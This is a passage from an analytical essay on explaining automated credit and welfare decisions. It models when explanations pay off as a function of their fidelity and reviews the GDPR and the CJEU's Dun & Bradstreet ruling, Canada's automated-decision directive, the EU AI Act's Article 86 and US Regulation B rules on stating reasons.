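- e is the error rate, meaning the share of refusals that are wrong
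- c is the share of these errors that a true explanation corrects
- q is the explanation's fidelity, treated here as the chance that it is true
- m is the harm of a misleading explanation, as a share of H
- K is the cost of producing the explanation.

The product ecq is the chance that a refusal is wrong and a true explanation gets it corrected. The term (1 − q)m is the expected harm from misleading explanations, as a share of H.

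Let e = 0.04, c = 0.3, q = 0.9, m = 0.05 and K = €5, and suppose a wrong refusal does H = €2,000 of harm. Among 10,000 refusals, 400 are wrong, 360 of these come with a true explanation, and 108 get corrected, which prevents €216,000 of harm. Another 1,000 people receive misleading explanations, which do €100 of harm each, or €100,000. Producing the explanations costs €50,000, so the lender's policy has a net benefit of €66,000, or €6.60 per refusal. If the other values stay the same, explaining is worthwhile once H exceeds about €862.

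The table shows the net benefit per refusal at other levels of fidelity:

| Fidelity (q) | H = €500 | H = €2,000 | H = €50,000 | Explaining pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | €1.00 | €19.00 | €595 | €417 |
| 0.95 | −€0.55 | €12.80 | €440 | €562 |
| 0.90 | −€2.10 | €6.60 | €285 | €862 |
| 0.85 | −€3.65 | €0.40 | €130 | €1,852 |
| 0.75 | −€6.75 | −€12.00 | −€180 | never |

Higher stakes justify spending more on accuracy. Raising fidelity from 0.90 to 0.95 is worth €6.20 per refusal when H is €2,000 and €155 when it is €50,000. But higher stakes cannot rescue an inaccurate explanation. In the bottom row, they only make it more harmful. The break-even fidelity is

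q = m / (ec + m)

which is about 0.81 here. H does not appear in the formula, so below this level an explanation never pays, however much is at stake.

The formula also partly supports those who prefer reliability in medicine. If the error rate falls from 4% to 1%, the break-even fidelity rises to 0.94, because there are fewer errors to correct but just as many misleading explanations. An explanation that was good enough for a less accurate model may therefore do more harm than good with a more accurate one.

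Vredenburgh's free experts have the opposite effect. If their help doubled the share of errors corrected to 60%, the break-even fidelity would fall to 0.68, although their wages would add to K. If there were no way to appeal, c would be zero and even a perfect explanation would correct no errors. Vredenburgh makes the same point about welfare, where people who know why the state denied them a benefit cannot get the decision overturned without an appeals process.

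The result depends heavily on q, and measured fidelity probably overstates it. The surrogates that hid the use of race from law students matched their model about 98% of the time, yet gave the wrong reasons. Fidelity can also vary between groups. If the toy lender's fidelity figures of 95% overall and 80% for students also held among refused applicants, and H were €2,000, explanations would do an average of €12.80 of good per refused applicant but €5.80 of harm per refused student.

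### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation includes only the benefit of correcting errors. Most refused applicants were refused correctly, but some of them could use a true explanation to qualify later, which would make explaining worthwhile at lower stakes. But an explanation may also help some people game the rule without becoming more likely to repay.

It also leaves out respect. A woman who loses her welfare payments has reason to resent a letter that gives no reasons, even if the decision was correct and nothing could have changed it. Some people will think this justifies an explanation that costs more than it saves. But respect does not justify an inaccurate explanation, because a false reason can be more insulting than an admission that the agency does not know the reason.

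Public accountability is missing as well. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that the public must be able to know how those who govern use their power, and to challenge them. This benefits many people besides the one who receives a letter. When the Australian method became public, the same information helped everyone with a false debt. Publishing a system's aims and error rates also costs about the same whether it makes a thousand decisions or a million, so it may be worth doing even where individual explanations are not.

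Two decisions with the same stakes may call for different explanations if only one of them can be reversed. A lender can reconsider a refused loan, but the mistaken removal of a healthy kidney is permanent. An explanation given after the operation cannot correct the mistake for that patient, so c is zero even though H is very large. The money is better spent before the operation, on trials, a second opinion, or an explanation that the surgeon has time to check.

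The audience matters because the same falsehood does less harm to someone who expects it. An applicant may take a surrogate's zero literally, while an engineer knows that it can stand for a small effect and can test the model herself. If the engineer's knowledge and testing cut m from 0.05 to 0.01 and nothing else changed, the break-even fidelity would fall from 0.81 to 0.45. A lender could then reasonably give its engineers a surrogate that it should not send to applicants.

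## What laws and public rules require

Loan applicants in the European Union may have a legal right to an explanation if they are refused, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 covers decisions made solely by software that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions only if it needs them for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to step in, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

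### The Dun & Bradstreet case

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on the meaning of that phrase on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, "CK" in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic. The company went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it had already told her enough. It had told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court decided that this information did not let her understand how her score was produced.

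Winning did not get her an explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, refused to act. It considered that Dun & Bradstreet had met its obligation, although the company had added nothing since losing. CK then went to court herself, and the Administrative Court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert's minimum was:

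- the personal data used for each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value she received for each factor
- the exact ranges within which different answers receive the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to hand over a list of scores that it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this.

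The company's account was easy to understand, but there was good reason to check it because there were clear signs that it was false. The information CK had received, including a score, showed very good credit standing, yet the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

The toy lender could produce the expert's list in a few minutes. The refused applicant would get her two answers, the formula 20J + 10P + 40JP and her 20 points, and could do the sum herself. With other applicants' scores, she could check whether the lender really used that formula. But a large neural network's formula is far too long for a person to work through, and the network has no fixed value for each factor, only attributions that depend on a choice of baseline.

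### What the Court required

The CJEU held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough by itself. But the company cannot refuse to give an explanation because its calculation is complicated. It has to describe the procedure so that she can understand which of her personal data it used. The CJEU's French press release adds that she should be able to understand how the company used them.

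The Court also said that the Austrian court could find it sufficiently clear to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. In such a counterfactual explanation, the toy lender could tell its applicant that she would have got the loan with a clean record. Because this omits her job, which the lender also used, the lender would probably have to list both inputs as well.

This is mostly functional transparency about a single decision, because CK learns what rule the company applied to her but not how its program works. The words "actually applied" add some run transparency. The Court said that if the real profile differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had described, CK could get access to the real one, and the company would have to explain how it had produced that profile. An accurate account of a rule the company had not used on her would not be enough.

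The judgment does not discuss surrogate models, so it is less clear whether a lender may use one as an explanation. The Court approved of simplification, citing official guidelines under which companies should find simple ways to describe their criteria and need not disclose the whole algorithm. But the surrogate 20J + 50P is a different rule from the lender's, not a shorter description of it. A cautious lender would therefore use a surrogate only to find claims it could then check on the real model, such as that a clean record would have been enough.

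### Checking the explanation and protecting secrets

The Austrian court had asked whether CK must be able to verify the explanation herself, because it worried that any company could otherwise provide incorrect information and make the right useless. The CJEU did not give her a way to verify it. It pointed out that Article 15 separately lets people see their data and check that the data are correct. An applicant can use this right to discover that a missed payment on her record belongs to somebody else, but not to find out whether the lender has described its rule truthfully. The Court did not adopt the expert's list or replace it with another.

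An authority or a court is better placed to check an explanation than the person who receives it. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it has to give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that EU law does not allow this.

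The GDPR also gives data protection authorities the power to obtain all the information they need from a company. An authority could therefore take Dun & Bradstreet's formula and the list of scores, test the explanation against them, and tell CK the result without showing her either. This would address much of the Austrian court's concern. But the ruling neither requires such a test nor specifies how closely the explanation should match the formula and scores.

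Enforcement has begun. Hamburg's data protection commissioner imposed a €492,000 fine in a case that illustrates the practical effect of the CJEU's rulings, according to Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's €492,000 Fine* (2025). The Dutch data protection authority published draft guidelines in April 2026. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) reports that they set requirements for the content, timing and presentation of explanations.

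Under these articles, a person has the right to an explanation when software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Once a decision meets that threshold, the same standard applies whatever the stakes, whether the decision concerns a phone contract or a mortgage. For human oversight, however, the EU data protection supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026) recommends more formal and robust arrangements where the risk to people is high, and accepts lighter ones where it is low.

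### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government grades its own software much more finely. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is based partly on the administrative law principle that more significant decisions require fairer procedures. The directive applies to administrative decisions, such as whether to grant a benefit or let someone into the country.

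Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Canada's directive also covers decisions that officials make with the help of software. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies even to a program that only shows the official a score or a summary of the file, but not to programs that apply a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. The directive does not apply to some institutions, including the tax agency and the armed forces.

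Before a department builds a system, it fills in a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels. These were the main requirements at each level in the 2023 version of the directive:

| Level | Likely impact | Explanation | Expert review | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | General explanation of common results, published online | None | Software may decide alone |
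| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Individual explanation with every refusal or regulatory action | At least one expert | Software may decide alone |
| III | High, ongoing and hard to reverse | As for level II | At least one expert | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | As for level II | At least two experts | A person makes the final decision |

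Instead of getting an expert review, a department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. If it consults experts, it must publish their review, or a plain summary of it, before the system goes into use. At level III the head of the department must also approve the system, and at level IV the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve it.

The government updated the directive in the summer of 2025, as IAB Canada's *Policy Summer Reading List* notes. The Government of Canada's October 2025 page, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, keeps the four levels and describes more demanding types of expert review and more human involvement at higher levels.

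In the 2023 text, the duty to explain increases only once, between levels I and II. Someone who loses a benefit for a month gets the same kind of explanation as someone who faces a permanent decision. The extra requirements at the higher levels are for outside review, approval and a human decision-maker. This seems sensible for irreversible decisions, such as the mistaken kidney operation.

The questionnaire measures more than the stakes, however. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points, and the level depends on the percentage scored:

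| Section | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Project | 22 |
| System | 17 |
| Algorithm | 15 |
| Type of decision | 8 |
| Impact | 52 |
| Data | 55 |

The questions about the algorithm include whether it can explain how it arrives at its outputs, so an opaque model can raise a system's level. But the questions about data count for slightly more than those about impact. A system that got the maximum points for the type of decision and its impact, and none for anything else, would score 60 out of 169, or 36%. That is level II, where software could make the decision alone. A real system would get some points elsewhere, but severe consequences do not guarantee a high level.

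Precautions can also lower the level. Another 41 questions cover measures such as consultation, audit trails and a way to appeal. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for these measures has its risk score reduced by 15%. A system with 90 risk points scores 53%, which puts it at level III. The reduction brings it to 45% and level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision, although the stakes for the people affected are the same. Rewarding a department for taking precautions is reasonable, but it is odd that doing so lets the department drop another precaution.

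A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so a missing answer to a question about risk makes the system look safer.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sorts systems by what people use them for. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as assessing people's creditworthiness. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include a section on creditworthiness assessment.

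Two articles deal with explanation. Article 13 requires companies that develop high-risk systems to supply instructions and to make the systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it properly. A bank that buys a credit model would benefit directly, and its customers only through the bank.

Under Article 86, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, a person affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the main elements of the decision and the part an AI system played in it. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the output of a system in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Cutter's *Explain yourself* points out that, unlike most duties in the Act, the duty to explain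 falls on the organisation that uses the system, because only that organisation knows what part the system played. It will often have to ask the developer how the system works.

Article 86 covers more decisions than the GDPR does, because it applies even if a loan officer makes the final choice, but it may entitle the applicant to less information. In an analysis of the CJEU's earlier ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, De Cooman argues that the GDPR's right to information does not apply when a human has effective control over each decision. The applicant can then rely only on Article 86, which De Cooman thinks does not cover the system's underlying logic. If this is right, a lender could reduce what it has to tell her by adding a human reviewer. It might only have to say that a loan officer refused her because of her payment record, after seeing the software's score.

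In July 2026, the EU postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The EU did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 86. The general starting date in the amended *Article 113* is still 2 August 2026, so the right in Article 86 already exists on paper.

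The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act may have no practical effect yet. The rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so a lender could argue that no system legally has that status. It could also rely on the Act's transitional rule, under which a high-risk system already in use when the postponed rules start to apply is covered only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that the EU would have postponed the article too if it had wanted to. Courts will have to settle this. Until they do, an applicant rejected by software without human involvement has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

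The Act's duties therefore depend mainly on whether a use is on the list. Article 13 will require the instructions to state how accurate the system is, but neither article requires anyone to measure how accurate the system's explanations are.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for denying credit long before they used machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that denies an application to give the specific, principal reasons. Under the official commentary on the regulation, these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. But the lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" can be enough.

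The toy lender could therefore write "missed payment" without having to add that a clean record would have got her the loan. An applicant with neither a stable job nor a clean record would receive two reasons, and might spend a year clearing her record without learning that the lender would still refuse her until she had a stable job.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, has issued two circulars on complex models. The first, from May 2022, says that lenders who use these models must still give specific reasons for denying credit, even if they do not fully understand the models themselves, according to Visbanking's *CFPB: Borrowers Entitled to Explanation for Credit Denial*. FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements* adds that a lender is responsible even if another company supplied the model. The second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024),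 says that lenders may not just pick a reason from the checklist on the CFPB's sample forms if none of the listed reasons is the real one.

A footnote to the 2022 circular comes closer to a test of fidelity than anything in the EU or Canadian rules. It states that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, which may not be possible for less interpretable models. It does not specify a measure or a minimum level of accuracy.

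The circulars may no longer be a reliable guide to how the CFPB will act, since it withdrew a number of guidance documents in 2025 and is reassessing its earlier policies. The duty to give reasons does not depend on the circulars, because it is in the law and the regulation. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, effective 21 July, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concerns these notices.

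One of the changes could still make the notices less useful. The amendment removed Regulation B's "effects test", under which a lending practice could be discriminatory because of its results, whatever the lender intended. An applicant who learns that her postcode counted against her may suspect that the model uses postcodes as a stand-in for race, but she can now do less with that information under this regulation.

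The duty to give reasons is no stricter when more is at stake. A lender must give a consumer the same kind of reasons for refusing a store card as for refusing a mortgage.

### Required to be true, but not tested

None of these rules sets a minimum fidelity. The EU and American rules require the explanation to be true in each case, because it must describe the procedure "actually applied" or the factors actually considered. In one way this is stricter than any threshold. If a lender's surrogate has 95% fidelity, applicants in the other 5% receive false explanations, and the lender cannot defend these by showing that most applicants received true ones.

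A rule that requires explanations to give the real factors is weaker in one respect, because nobody has to look for false explanations. The surrogate models that hid a bail model's use of race from law students would break such a rule, but they would probably have passed even a strict fidelity threshold. Someone has to test the real model to catch an explanation like that.

The Canadian directive requires a department that buys software from a company to keep the right to access and test it, and to let outside auditors do so, in case of an investigation or a court case. Departments also have to release source code that the government owns, with exceptions for secret data. Source code is more useful for understanding hand-written programs than neural networks. Departments must test for bias and monitor results, but the directive does not require them to test whether the explanations they send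 out are correct.

CK had an unusual advantage because her very good score was hard to reconcile with the refusal. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a false explanation with a low score, she would have had much less reason to doubt it.
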